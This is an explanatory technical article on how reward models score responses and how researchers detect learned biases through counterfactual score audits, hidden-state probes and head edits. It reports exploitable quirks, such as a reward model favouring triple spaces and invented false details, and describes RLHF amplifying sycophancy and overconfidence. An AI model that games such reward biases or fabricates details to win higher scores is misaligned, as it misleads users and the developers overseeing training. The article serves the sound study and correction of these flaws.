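# How hidden-state probes and scalar scores reveal learned biases in reward models

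## What is a reward model, and what counts as a learned bias in one?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the scalar score, which estimates how good people would find the response. Developers use this score to train or steer the language models behind chat assistants. The practice comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

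People who could not write a formula for a good answer can usually pick the better of two, which makes their choices useful for training a reward model. But those choices also follow patterns that have little to do with quality. People may choose an answer because it is longer, sounds more confident, or agrees with the person asking, and a model trained on their choices can learn these patterns too. Researchers can look for them in the model's score and in the internal activations from which the model computes it.

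### From a language model to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a transformer, a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a vector of numbers called the hidden state. Each layer updates that vector with information from earlier tokens. The vector for "bank" starts out the same in "river bank" and "savings bank", and the two vectors then diverge as the layers add information from the preceding word. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, the vector has 2,048 entries.

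An ordinary language model ends in a component that turns the last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers remove that component and put a single linear layer in its place, the reward head:

r = w·h + b

Here h is the last layer's hidden state at the last token of the response, w is a weight vector of the same length, w·h is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and b is a constant. The last token is the natural choice because no position can draw on later tokens, so only the final position can draw on the whole response. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that the standard recipe discards the outputs at all the other positions, both in training and in use.

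*CRISP* (2026) is a typical recent case. It adds a head with random starting weights to two Qwen3 models, of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and trains the head and the transformer together, so training changes the hidden states as well as w. *OR Else* (2026) instead freezes the transformer and trains a small network with one hidden layer on top of it, so r is not a linear function of h. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, omit b, and the omission is harmless.

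Other designs are also called reward models. An implicit reward model, as Razin and colleagues use the term, has no head. Its score comes from the probability that a language model assigns to the response, relative to a reference model. A generative reward model is a language model that writes out a verdict. Neither has the single weight vector w that makes the standard design so convenient to analyse. In the standard design, anything that affects the score must do so through h, and the difference in score between two responses is exactly w·(h₁ − h₂).

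### Training on pairs

Each training example consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks the one an annotator preferred. The annotator may be a person or another language model. The usual way to turn such labels into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p and assumes that item 1 beats item 2 with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Setting p equal to e^r and dividing through gives

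P(response 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If a reward model scores two responses 2.1 and 1.5, the gap is 0.6, and the model predicts that an annotator would choose the first response with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.6)), or about 65%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. The loss on this pair is 0.44 if the annotator chose the first response and 1.04 if the annotator chose the second. If the two scores were equal, the loss would be log 2, or about 0.69, for either choice.

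It is worth seeing what one training step does to the head. For a single pair, gradient descent moves w in the direction

(1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)) · (h_chosen − h_rejected).

The first factor sets the size of the step. It is 0.35 for a correctly ordered pair with a gap of 0.6, and 0.05 once the gap reaches 3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the factor as largest for pairs with similar scores, though it is larger still for pairs that the model has in the wrong order. The second factor matters more for bias. It contains every difference between the two hidden states, and nothing in the update separates quality from the rest. If chosen responses in the data are longer on average, the differences share a component that goes with length, and w acquires some weight on it. (Preference labels are only one route for a bias; pretraining, instruction tuning and the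 response texts themselves are others.)

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of −7.9 and −8.5 give the same 65% probability as 2.1 and 1.5. The constant b cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so Razin and colleagues can safely omit it. Before comparing several reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore had to shift each model's scores so that the starting language model's average score was zero.

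The constant added to the scores can also differ between prompts. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt and subtracting 3 from the score of every response to another would leave each training comparison unchanged, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A score of 3 on a poem and 1 on an answer to a tax question therefore do not show that the poem is better. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), training fixes scores only up to a shift, and comparisons are meaningful only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. Lambert describes the output as the relative likelihood that annotators would choose a piece of text, which is accurate if the likelihood is understood as relative to a competing response.

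### Why a small bias does not stay small

Developers use the score in three main ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N responses to a prompt and the system returns the highest-scoring one, without changing the language model. In data filtering, developers use the scores to decide which examples to keep for further training. One version, rejection sampling, generates perhaps 10 to 30 responses per prompt and fine-tunes the language model on the highest-scoring ones.

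Filtering is also where people most easily forget that scores from different prompts are not comparable. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Picking the best response to each prompt yields five training examples. Picking the five highest-scoring responses overall yields two for the third prompt and none for the fifth, but this selection relies on comparisons between prompts, which the training objective does not constrain.

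All three uses push towards high scores, and that pressure amplifies a small bias that points the same way on every prompt. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) describe the mathematics in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. The usual reinforcement learning objective is the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The exact solution, which real algorithms only approximate, multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(βr), then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. Here r is the response's score, and a larger β means a weaker penalty and so stronger optimisation.

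Suppose that half of the starting model's responses are long and half are short, that they are equally good, and that the reward model scores every long response 0.2 higher than every short one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap corresponds to a predicted preference of only 55% for the long response, but its effect on the optimised model grows with β. The optimised model writes long responses 55% of the time at β = 1, 73% at β = 5, 88% at β = 10, and 98% at β = 20.

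Best-of-N behaves similarly. Suppose the scores of short responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those of equally good long responses between 0.1 and 1.1. If a response drawn at random is long half of the time, the best of 4 is long 59% of the time, the best of 16 is long 78% of the time, and the best of 64 is almost always long, because only long responses can score above 1. The sharp upper limits on scores in this example exaggerate the effect. When scores have long tails, the share of long responses grows more slowly and can level off. According to Shapira and colleagues' analysis, the effect depends on whether responses with the attribute are over-represented among the highest scores, and a few extreme scores can decide that even when the averages point the other way. If the starting model almost never produces the attribute, or almost always does, optimisation can do little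 to change its frequency.

Random errors in the score do less harm of this kind. They waste some of the optimisation, but they favour different attributes on different prompts, so they do not add up to a change in style. With a consistent bias, the optimised model's score can keep rising while its answers get no better. Gao and colleagues use the word overoptimization for the point at which further gains in score make the true objective worse. Lambert points out that this differs from overfitting because the score also rises on new prompts.

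### Learned bias and encoded attribute

A learned bias is a systematic change in a reward model's score caused by an attribute that should make no difference when quality is the same.

To test whether an attribute causes a change in reward, researchers can compare a counterfactual pair: two responses to one prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, only in that attribute. For length, the pair could be a correct solution to an arithmetic problem and the same solution with every step restated. Checking whether long responses generally score higher than short ones is a weaker test, because long responses often contain more, and a reward model that scores them higher may be right. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) require only that length make no difference to reward when the correctness of the answer stays the same, so a reward model need not be neutral about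 length overall. By this standard, a penalty on length is as much a bias as a bonus.

"Systematic" means the effect remains when averaged over many prompts. If a single padded solution scores 0.6 above its plain version, the gap may come from a phrase that happened to raise the score.

The hardest part of identifying a bias is deciding whether an attribute should affect the score. This is a judgement about what makes an answer good, and for some attributes it depends on the case. Fein and colleagues want a reward model to rank a confident correct answer above a hedged correct one, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. The bias is a preference for confident wording whether or not the answer is right. Similarly, Shapira and colleagues measure agreement with the user regardless of truth, but count it as sycophancy only when the user's belief is false.

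An encoded attribute, by contrast, is one that can be read from the hidden state, whether or not it moves the score. For example, h may well encode length, because a pretrained transformer has learned to continue text of every kind, and its position in a text is useful for that. Whether the reward model rewards length depends on whether w gives any net weight to the direction in which h varies with length. If it gives none, the length bias is zero, even if length can be read perfectly from h. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same separation in its method for editing reward heads. It trains coordinates to detect an attribute, but these don't show how the head depends on that attribute, so it estimates the dependence in a separate step.

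### Linear probes and AUC

The linear probe is the standard tool for finding encoded attributes. It is a linear classifier or direction that researchers fit to hidden states to read off one attribute. *How Much is Left?* (2026), which probes ordinary language models for the number of tokens still to come, explains why the probe is kept simple. A single linear layer cannot compute its target from weak features, so when it succeeds, the hidden states probably already held the information in an accessible form.

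A logistic probe, one of two common kinds, estimates the probability of the attribute from a hidden state h as σ(v·h + c). To build one for length, a researcher might collect the hidden states of 500 long and 500 short responses, fit v and c so that the long ones get a high probability, and test the probe on fresh responses. Bradley–Terry training of a linear head on a frozen transformer is the same procedure, applied to the difference between two hidden states, with "preferred" as the label.

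A difference-of-means probe needs no fitting because its direction is simply the average hidden state with the attribute minus the average without it. Fein and colleagues build one for hedging from pairs of answers with the same content, one of which opens with an expression of doubt. If hidden states had only two entries, and the averages were (3, 1) for hedged answers and (1, 1) for direct ones, the difference would be (2, 0), which scales to the unit direction (1, 0). The probe's reading for a new answer would then be the first entry of its hidden state. This kind of probe ignores how widely the hidden states scatter around their averages, whereas a logistic probe can learn to give less weight to a noisy entry.

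A researcher can fit either kind of probe at any layer. Fein and colleagues use the last layer and last token, so their probe takes the same vector as the reward head. A probe at a middle layer uses information that later layers may still transform or drop.

Researchers often grade a probe by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen example with the attribute gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a probe for hedging gives three hedged answers readings of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three direct answers readings of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The hedged answer has the higher reading in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The AUC depends only on the order of the readings, so it stays the same if every gap between them shrinks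 to a thousandth of its size.

One can also compute an AUC from the scalar score, using r instead of the probe's reading, but pooling responses to different prompts mixes in the arbitrary shifts in score between prompts. Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure for scores, avoids this problem because both responses in each pair answer the same prompt. Razin and colleagues define it as the share of pairs in which the chosen response outscores the rejected one, with ties counting half.

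## What can be learned from the score alone?

Anyone who can run a reward model can measure a learned bias directly by editing a response and seeing how the score changes. This doesn't require access to hidden states.

### Averaging over counterfactual pairs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a reward model favours confident wording. The auditor collects counterfactual pairs for many prompts and averages the differences in score. For an attribute A, this average is the bias strength:

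R(A) = E[R(x, y with A) − R(x, y without A)]

Here x is a prompt, y is a response to it, and E stands for the average over prompts and pairs.

In the following invented example, the auditor starts with five hedged answers and asks a language model to rewrite each one in confident wording.

| Prompt | Hedged original | Confident rewrite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.4 | +0.5 |
| 2 | −3.9 | −3.1 | +0.8 |
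| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 5.2 | +0.7 |
| 5 | −1.6 | −1.0 | +0.6 |

The confident versions score 0.5 points higher than the originals on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size gives the confident version a 62% chance of being preferred. Pairing helps so much because the originals' scores span more than eight points, while the differences within pairs span less than one. Five pairs are still too few for a precise estimate, as the 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from about 0.06 to 0.94.

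Someone still has to decide whether the attribute should raise the score. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) leaves that decision to a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It counts an attribute as a bias if R(A) is above zero and the judge prefers the response with the attribute in fewer than half of the pairs. This is a demanding standard, because a harmless verbal habit that the reward model favors does not count as a bias if the judge is indifferent to it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares reward models with people instead. Its measure of preference for the longer response was 60.1% for reward models and 33.7% for people.

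### When a rewrite changes two things

The test isolates the effect of confident wording only if the two versions in each pair differ in nothing else. Suppose the five hedged originals contained typos, the language model corrected them while rewriting, and the corrections raised each score by 0.4 points. Confident wording would then account for only 0.1 of the average difference of 0.5, and a reader could not tell this from the table.

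*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewriting twice. In the example, the auditor would ask the language model to turn the confident versions back into hedged ones. The typos stay corrected, so the new hedged versions score 2.3, −3.5, 1.1, 4.9 and −1.2. Subtracting these from the confident versions' scores gives +0.1, +0.4, −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2, which average 0.1.

Whether a film review begins with a vowel should not affect its score, so Reber and colleagues used this attribute to test the double-rewrite method. They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos unasked, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o restored the opening vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score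 by two points, whereas comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

Their proof that the correction works assumes that the unintended changes are the same in both directions and that their effect on the score simply adds to that of the attribute. The first assumption probably holds less well for length, because a rewriter tends to add content when it lengthens an answer and remove some when it shortens one. With the correction, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length on several leading reward models than a plain comparison of long and short responses had suggested. They conclude that reported length bias may largely be an artefact of comparing unmatched responses. This leaves open how strong the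 bias is in any particular reward model.

### Letting a language model propose the attributes

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models' scores for biases they had named in advance. This method misses any bias nobody thought to name. Wang and colleagues therefore use language models to suggest possible biases as well as to write the response pairs that test for them.

The procedure starts from 20 handwritten topics, such as requests for Python help or questions about events that never happened. Six open language models answer prompts on each topic, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model compares several scored answers to the same prompt and suggests attributes that the high-scoring ones share. After merging near-duplicates, the procedure keeps 64 candidate attributes and refines them over five rounds. In each round, a rewriter adds each attribute to sampled answers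 to estimate how much the reward model and the judge favor it. The procedure keeps the candidates that best combine a high reward with a low rating from the judge, and a language model writes variations on them for the next round.

The target was Skywork-V2-8B, a Bradley–Terry reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The most surprising bias found was that the model gave higher scores to text with triple spaces between words. The search that found it began with a typing error in one sampled answer to a political question. The first candidate, minor spelling errors, lowered the score by 0.40, and a variation, doubled words, lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spaces between words, raised the score by 0.91, and the search ended at triple spaces, which raised it by 0.41. The judge preferred the triple-spaced version in only 3% of pairs.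 The effect appeared on most, but not all, topics where users want conversational text.

A second discovery has more obvious consequences. On questions about made-up events, the search flagged answers that included a brief quotation from a named official. The researchers suspected a broader pattern, so they wrote and tested their own attribute, which was the inclusion of specific, plausible false details about the event. It raised the score by 2.52 on average, which corresponds to a predicted preference of about 93% for the fabricated version, but the judge preferred that version in only 16% of pairs. The quotation was one case of this broader pattern, which is a good reason to read the pairs as well as the list of attributes that a search returns.

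A search through hundreds of candidates will turn up some that look good by luck, so Wang and colleagues retested those that passed on new prompts. They used rewriters from three companies, corrected for the number of candidates, and removed by hand any attribute that people would not find undesirable. This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. In a final test on unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. To count as significant, a candidate needed results that agreed for at least two of the three rewriters. Score differences on individual pairs had a correlation of only about 0.5 between rewriters, so a result from one rewriter alone would be less reliable.

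Statistics cannot determine whether an attribute is undesirable. For example, one of the 17 candidate attributes is suggesting that a user distressed by a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional, and some people would want a reward model to favour that.

The search can also miss biases. When the researchers planted biases in a reward model, the first step could find them even in very noisy scores, but it did poorly if almost none or almost all of the sampled answers had the attribute. Later variations can reach rarer attributes, as the triple spaces show, but they need a starting point.

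In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to compare two responses scored by a reward model and name concrete behaviours that might explain the gap in scores. To check a suggestion, they add the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one. They count the suggestion as confirmed only if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. They then train the language model further on both confirmed and failed suggestions.

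For one target reward model, training with this feedback raised the share of confirmed suggestions from an explainer built on Qwen3-4B from 32% to 48%. GPT-4o, a capable model without this training, reached 36%. Most of its explanations therefore failed the check, which is a reason not to trust an explanation of a score until it has been tested by intervention.

He and colleagues then used the explanations to repair reward models. They inserted suspected bias behaviours into responses that people had rejected, made sure the chosen responses were still better, and fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs. The repaired models did better on reward-hacking benchmarks and largely kept their general ability to judge responses.

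### Scoring every possible one-token answer

Rewriting responses covers only a tiny part of the space of possible responses. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) limited responses to a single token so that they could test every one. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. Scores from the same model are comparable because all the answers respond to one prompt.

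The reward models' rankings differed more than their similar purpose would suggest, even between two models from the same developer. The one built on Gemma 2 ranked "LOVE", "wonder" and "hope" near the top and violent words and slurs at the bottom. It gave "blacks" almost the same score as "killers". The one built on Llama 3.2 ranked "freedom" first, and its lowest-ranked tokens were mostly fragments of computer code. They also included "homosexuals", which scored −11.3, while the average token scored about −6.8. Only one token in the published ranking scored lower than "homosexuals".

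Most plural nouns are poor answers to the question, so a low score for a word that names a group of people is not in itself a bias. A score near the very bottom, below thousands of meaningless fragments, is harder to justify. Christian and colleagues suggest that the cause is preference data in which such words appear disproportionately often in unsafe or rejected responses, but the scores alone cannot confirm this.

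The exhaustive test also showed a preference for common words. Frequent words tend to be more positive, so the researchers controlled for the emotional tone of each word. More frequent words still scored significantly higher in 5 of the 10 models for "greatest", 2 for "best" and 8 for "worst". Because the preference appears even when the question is reversed, it is unlikely to come from what the words mean as answers. Rankings also depended partly on the base model, even after the researchers accounted for each reward model's benchmark position. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) later studied this pattern directly in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.

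An assistant rarely answers in one token, so a word's score as a complete answer may be a poor guide to its effect inside a paragraph. The frequency result is also a correlation across different words, since nobody can make a word more common while keeping everything else about it the same.

### What an average can hide

R(A) is a single number for a whole set of prompts. If lists raise the score by 1.2 on how-to questions, which make up a quarter of the prompts, and lower it by 0.4 on the rest, the average is zero. The auditor would report no bias, but developers who optimise against this reward model would get more lists in how-to answers and fewer elsewhere.

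An average over a broad set of prompts can hide a bias that appears on only some of them. On a mixture of 512 prompts, Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B favoured bold text but had no preference for lists. On 64 how-to prompts, it also strongly favoured lists. A preference for lists may be reasonable in a how-to guide, but the broad average would have hidden an unreasonable preference just as well. Splitting the prompts by topic reveals such a bias only if the bias varies by topic. For instance, confident wording might raise the scores of wrong answers and lower the scores of right ones, and a split by topic would miss that.

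The tested responses may also differ from those that a language model will produce in training. Wang and colleagues point out that a bias they find may never matter, because some of the attributes are very far from anything the language model would write. Triple spacing is probably one of them. A more serious problem is that testing can miss biases that do matter. Reinforcement learning changes what the language model writes, so the reward model ends up scoring responses that were rare or absent when the auditor tested it.

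### The same audit, different trained models

The mismatch matters most after someone has tried to fix a bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing one bias from a reward model can push the language model towards another, and that score tests on a fixed set of responses cannot rule this out.

A simple correction for length works as follows. The developer takes a set of audit responses, estimates how much the score depends on length when other measured attributes are held fixed, and subtracts that dependence:

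corrected score = score − g · length

Here g is the estimated slope. The developer chose g so that the corrected score has no remaining linear dependence on length in the audit responses. A length audit on the same data will therefore always pass, and passing it gives no information about what comes next.

Lamparth and colleagues test the correction by comparing two language models, one trained on the original score and one on the corrected score. They check whether the true quality of the responses changed and whether any other unwanted attribute became more or less common.

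| Change in true quality | Other unwanted attributes stay the same | Another unwanted attribute shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| None | No effect | Bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

Their central theorem is that audit data cannot distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. They construct four cases with the same audit responses, reward model, correction and true quality. The cases differ only in the language model at the start of optimisation, but each ends in a different one of the four outcomes. Every statistic an auditor could compute from the audit data, including accuracy and win rate, is identical in all four cases, even if the auditor knows the true quality of each response.

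An invented example shows how the starting model can make such a difference. Suppose a reward model gives long responses 1 extra point and a correction removes it. Two language models each write long responses half of the time. The first sounds overconfident in 30% of its responses, whatever their length. The second sounds overconfident in 10% of its long responses and 50% of its short ones. With β = 2 in the formula e^(βr), optimising against the original score makes 88% of each model's responses long, and the correction brings this back to 50%. The first model's rate of overconfidence stays at 30%, but the second's doubles from 15% to 30%, although the reward model never rewarded overconfidence. No test on a fixed set of audit responses could have predicted which of these two outcomes would occur.

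The theorem shows that audit data can fail to distinguish the outcomes, but not how often this happens in practice. Its construction also depends on audit responses that do not come from the starting model, though this is normal for reward model benchmarks.

The experimental evidence comes from a training run with a length penalty. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the same reward model in which Wang and colleagues found the triple-space effect. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and repeated each setting with four random seeds. From no penalty to the largest one, the following changed:

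| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence for telling right answers from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the damage came from the penalty rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

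It is less certain how well the label "substitution" fits this result. The rise in stated confidence is small compared with the 15-percentage-point loss in accuracy, and a heavy length penalty could harm open-ended answers directly, without shifting pressure to a second bias. Lamparth and colleagues plausibly suggest that the penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words, but the experiment covers only one language model and one reward model, with penalties set by hand. A correlation between length and another attribute makes substitution possible but does not guarantee it. The same researchers found elsewhere that, among 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, yet sycophancy did not change significantly under the length penalty.

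Their tests of published corrections show a more ordinary way an audit can mislead. One method fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. When all prompts in AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, were pooled, this reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But training a language model involves comparing responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models now tended to give longer responses lower scores, and for three of them the correlation was further from zero than before the correction. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, all five favoured longer responses, and in one case the accuracy of best-of-N selection fell by 3.6 points.

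Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on bias mitigation and found none that reported enough to establish success by their definition. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues reran the tests. Another twelve reported quality gains after optimisation but not the effect on a stated set of other biases. The remaining 13 did not measure quality after optimisation.

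According to a second theorem, it would be enough to measure true quality and the frequency of every relevant unwanted attribute, both on audit data and on responses from the optimised language models. In practice, the researchers recommend running best-of-N selection or a short round of reinforcement learning from at least two different starting models, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy throughout. True quality is available only in theory, so accuracy on questions with known answers has to stand in for it. The guarantee covers only the listed attributes, so a bias can still move to one that nobody is measuring.

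## How can a bias be present in the hidden state and barely visible in the score?

The reward head computes a single score, r = w·h + b, from the thousands of numbers in the final hidden state h, so most of what h contains doesn't affect the score. Any h can be split into a part parallel to w and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part has a dot product of zero with w, so it adds nothing to the score. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where h has 4,096 entries, the perpendicular part can change in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score.

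An attribute may lie in a direction of the hidden state that doesn't affect the score. With w = (2, 0), for example, a probe on the second entry of h could separate confident from hedged responses perfectly, yet confident wording wouldn't change any score.

An ordinary language model's output also leaves out some of the information in the hidden state, though less than a reward model's score does. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) considers a model that picks one of four emotions. The relative scores of the four options depend on three directions in the final hidden state, and information outside them cannot directly change the choice. A standard reward model's score depends on only one direction.

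### A bias with an AUC of 0.58 or 0.99999

A trained head is unlikely to give an attribute a weight of exactly zero, so suppose instead that w = (2, 0.1). The first entry of h encodes content quality and has a standard deviation of 1 across responses. The second entry averages +3 for confident responses and −3 for hedged ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The two entries vary independently.

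A probe on the second entry has an AUC of about 0.99999, because the averages for confident and hedged responses lie six standard deviations apart. In the score, confident wording adds 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 on average and hedging subtracts 0.3, so the averages differ by 0.6. But differences in content spread the scores with a standard deviation of 2. The chance that a random confident response outscores a random hedged one is Φ(0.6 / (2√2)) = Φ(0.21), or about 0.58, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An auditor who compared 50 confident responses with 50 unrelated hedged ones at the usual 5% significance level would miss the effect about two times in three.

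On counterfactual pairs with equal content, the first entry cancels, so the difference in score is 0.1 times the difference in the second entry, which averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of only 0.14. The confident version scores lower in about one pair in 90,000. The score now separates the two kinds exactly as well as the probe does, because the difference in score is the difference in the probe's reading multiplied by 0.1.

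So the claim that the score does not show a bias is incomplete without saying which test was used on the score. A bias can also be harmful even when its weight is small. In this example, the cosine between w and the attribute direction is only 0.05, but optimisation at β = 5 would raise the share of confident responses from 50% to 95%.

Fein and colleagues report something similar for length. They trained linear classifiers on the final hidden states of five reward models to tell padded correct answers from concise ones. The AUC was at least 0.996 for the four newer models and 0.84 for an older one built on DeBERTa. They also correlated score with length among 64 ordinary answers to each arithmetic question. The correlation was between −0.03 and 0.03 for the four newer models and 0.30 for the DeBERTa model, so the only model whose score clearly followed length was the one whose classifier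 performed worst.

The newer models still had a length bias, though. When Fein and colleagues held correctness fixed and padded the answers from an average of 171 words to 477, they found a significant effect in all five. Lengths among the 64 ordinary answers probably varied less than that, and other differences between the answers would have made any effect even harder to detect.

### What projection does to the score

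Null-space projection offers a direct check on whether the head uses a probe direction. If p is the direction, scaled to length 1, the projection replaces h with

h′ = h − α(p·h)p.

At a strength of α = 1, this removes the whole component along p. Passing h′ through the head gives r′ = w·h − α(p·h)(w·p) + b, so the score changes by

Δr = −α(w·p)(p·h).

The factor p·h is the probe's reading for the response, and w·p is the head's weight on the probe direction. The probe's AUC depends only on the readings, so it can be high even when w·p is zero, in which case projection leaves every score unchanged. For two responses to the same prompt, projection changes the difference between their scores by −α(w·p)(p·(h₁ − h₂)), so any part of the reading that both responses share cancels.

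In the example, p = (0, 1) and w·p = 0.1. Full projection lowers the scores of confident responses by 0.3 on average and raises those of hedged responses by 0.3. This removes the gap of 0.6 between them, and the AUC of the score falls from 0.58 to 0.50. With α = 0.5, a gap of 0.3 remains. With α = 2, the gap is 0.6 again, but hedged responses score higher.

One can get the same scores by leaving h alone and changing the head to w′ = w − α(w·p)p. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edits reward heads this way, removing several directions at once. Its chosen strengths, between 1.10 and 2.50, reverse the sign of the head's weight on the unwanted directions instead of only deleting that weight. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu and colleagues) has the same algebraic form and lets the strength differ between attributes. To decide which edits a new dataset needs, it ranks attributes both by how strongly the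 reward varies with them and by how much the edit changes the scores. The first measure can be high just because confident answers in the data happen to be better. The second is the average size of Δr, so it depends on the head's weight.

The formula holds for any p, even one that captures the bias poorly. If the confident responses used to build a difference-of-means probe were also slightly better, by 0.5 in the first entry, p would point partly towards content and w·p would be 0.27 instead of 0.1. The fitting method also matters. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that probes fitted by ordinary least squares without regularisation could decode their target but still fail when researchers intervened along their directions.

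*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) measured the angle between w and six concept directions in two 8-billion-parameter reward models. In an early Skywork model, the cosines ran from 0.245 for hedging to 0.340 for agreement. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with w, so the head is clearly sensitive to these concepts. In the other model, ArmoRM, no cosine exceeded 0.08. But these cosines are only a rough guide, because they use ArmoRM's average direction and the model combines 19 objectives with weights that depend on the prompt.

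Nadaf also added each concept direction to the hidden state in varying amounts, and the Skywork score rose in a straight line. The formula r = w·h + b produces a straight line for any vector added just before the head, including a random one, so this result doesn't show that the model represents the concepts linearly, though Nadaf takes it as a strong sign that it does. The slope divided by the cosine is about 2.9 for all six concepts, which also follows from the formula. Oddly, hedging and confidence both raise the score by similar amounts. The six directions probably share a component, such as general elaboration, that has little to do with their names.

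### Four reasons for a flat score

Suppose a probe finds an attribute easily, but the average difference in score is close to zero. At least four situations could produce this.

| Situation | Score differences in counterfactual pairs | What tells it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded and unused | Close to zero in each pair | The differences stay close to zero on new kinds of prompt |
| Used weakly | Small, mostly with the same sign | The average stays away from zero as the auditor adds pairs |
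| Used in opposite directions on different inputs | Often large, with both signs | Splitting the prompts separates the signs |
| Used only on inputs not tested | Close to zero on the prompts tested | Other kinds of prompt show an effect |

Networks retain information they don't use. In controlled tests on synthetic data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could extract a property with high accuracy even when the task did not require it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues looked for such properties in BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They repeatedly trained a linear classifier for a property and projected out the directions it used, until a new classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from what remained. As a control, they removed the same number of random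 directions.

A probe identified a word's part of speech 92% of the time, and removing that information cut BERT's accuracy from 94% to 62%, compared with 90% for the control. A probe could also tell whether a word ended a phrase with 83% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing. Removing that information raised BERT's accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. Across six properties, probe accuracy showed almost no correlation with the damage done by removal, though six is a small sample for estimating a correlation.

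The score may use the feature only weakly, as in the example with w = (2, 0.1). A reward model gives the same score each time it reads the same response, so there is no measurement noise within a pair. The uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts and from whatever else the rewrite changed. No number of pairs can establish that the weight is exactly zero. The auditor has to decide what range of score gaps would be harmless, given how strongly the developer means to optimise, and show that the confidence interval lies inside that range.

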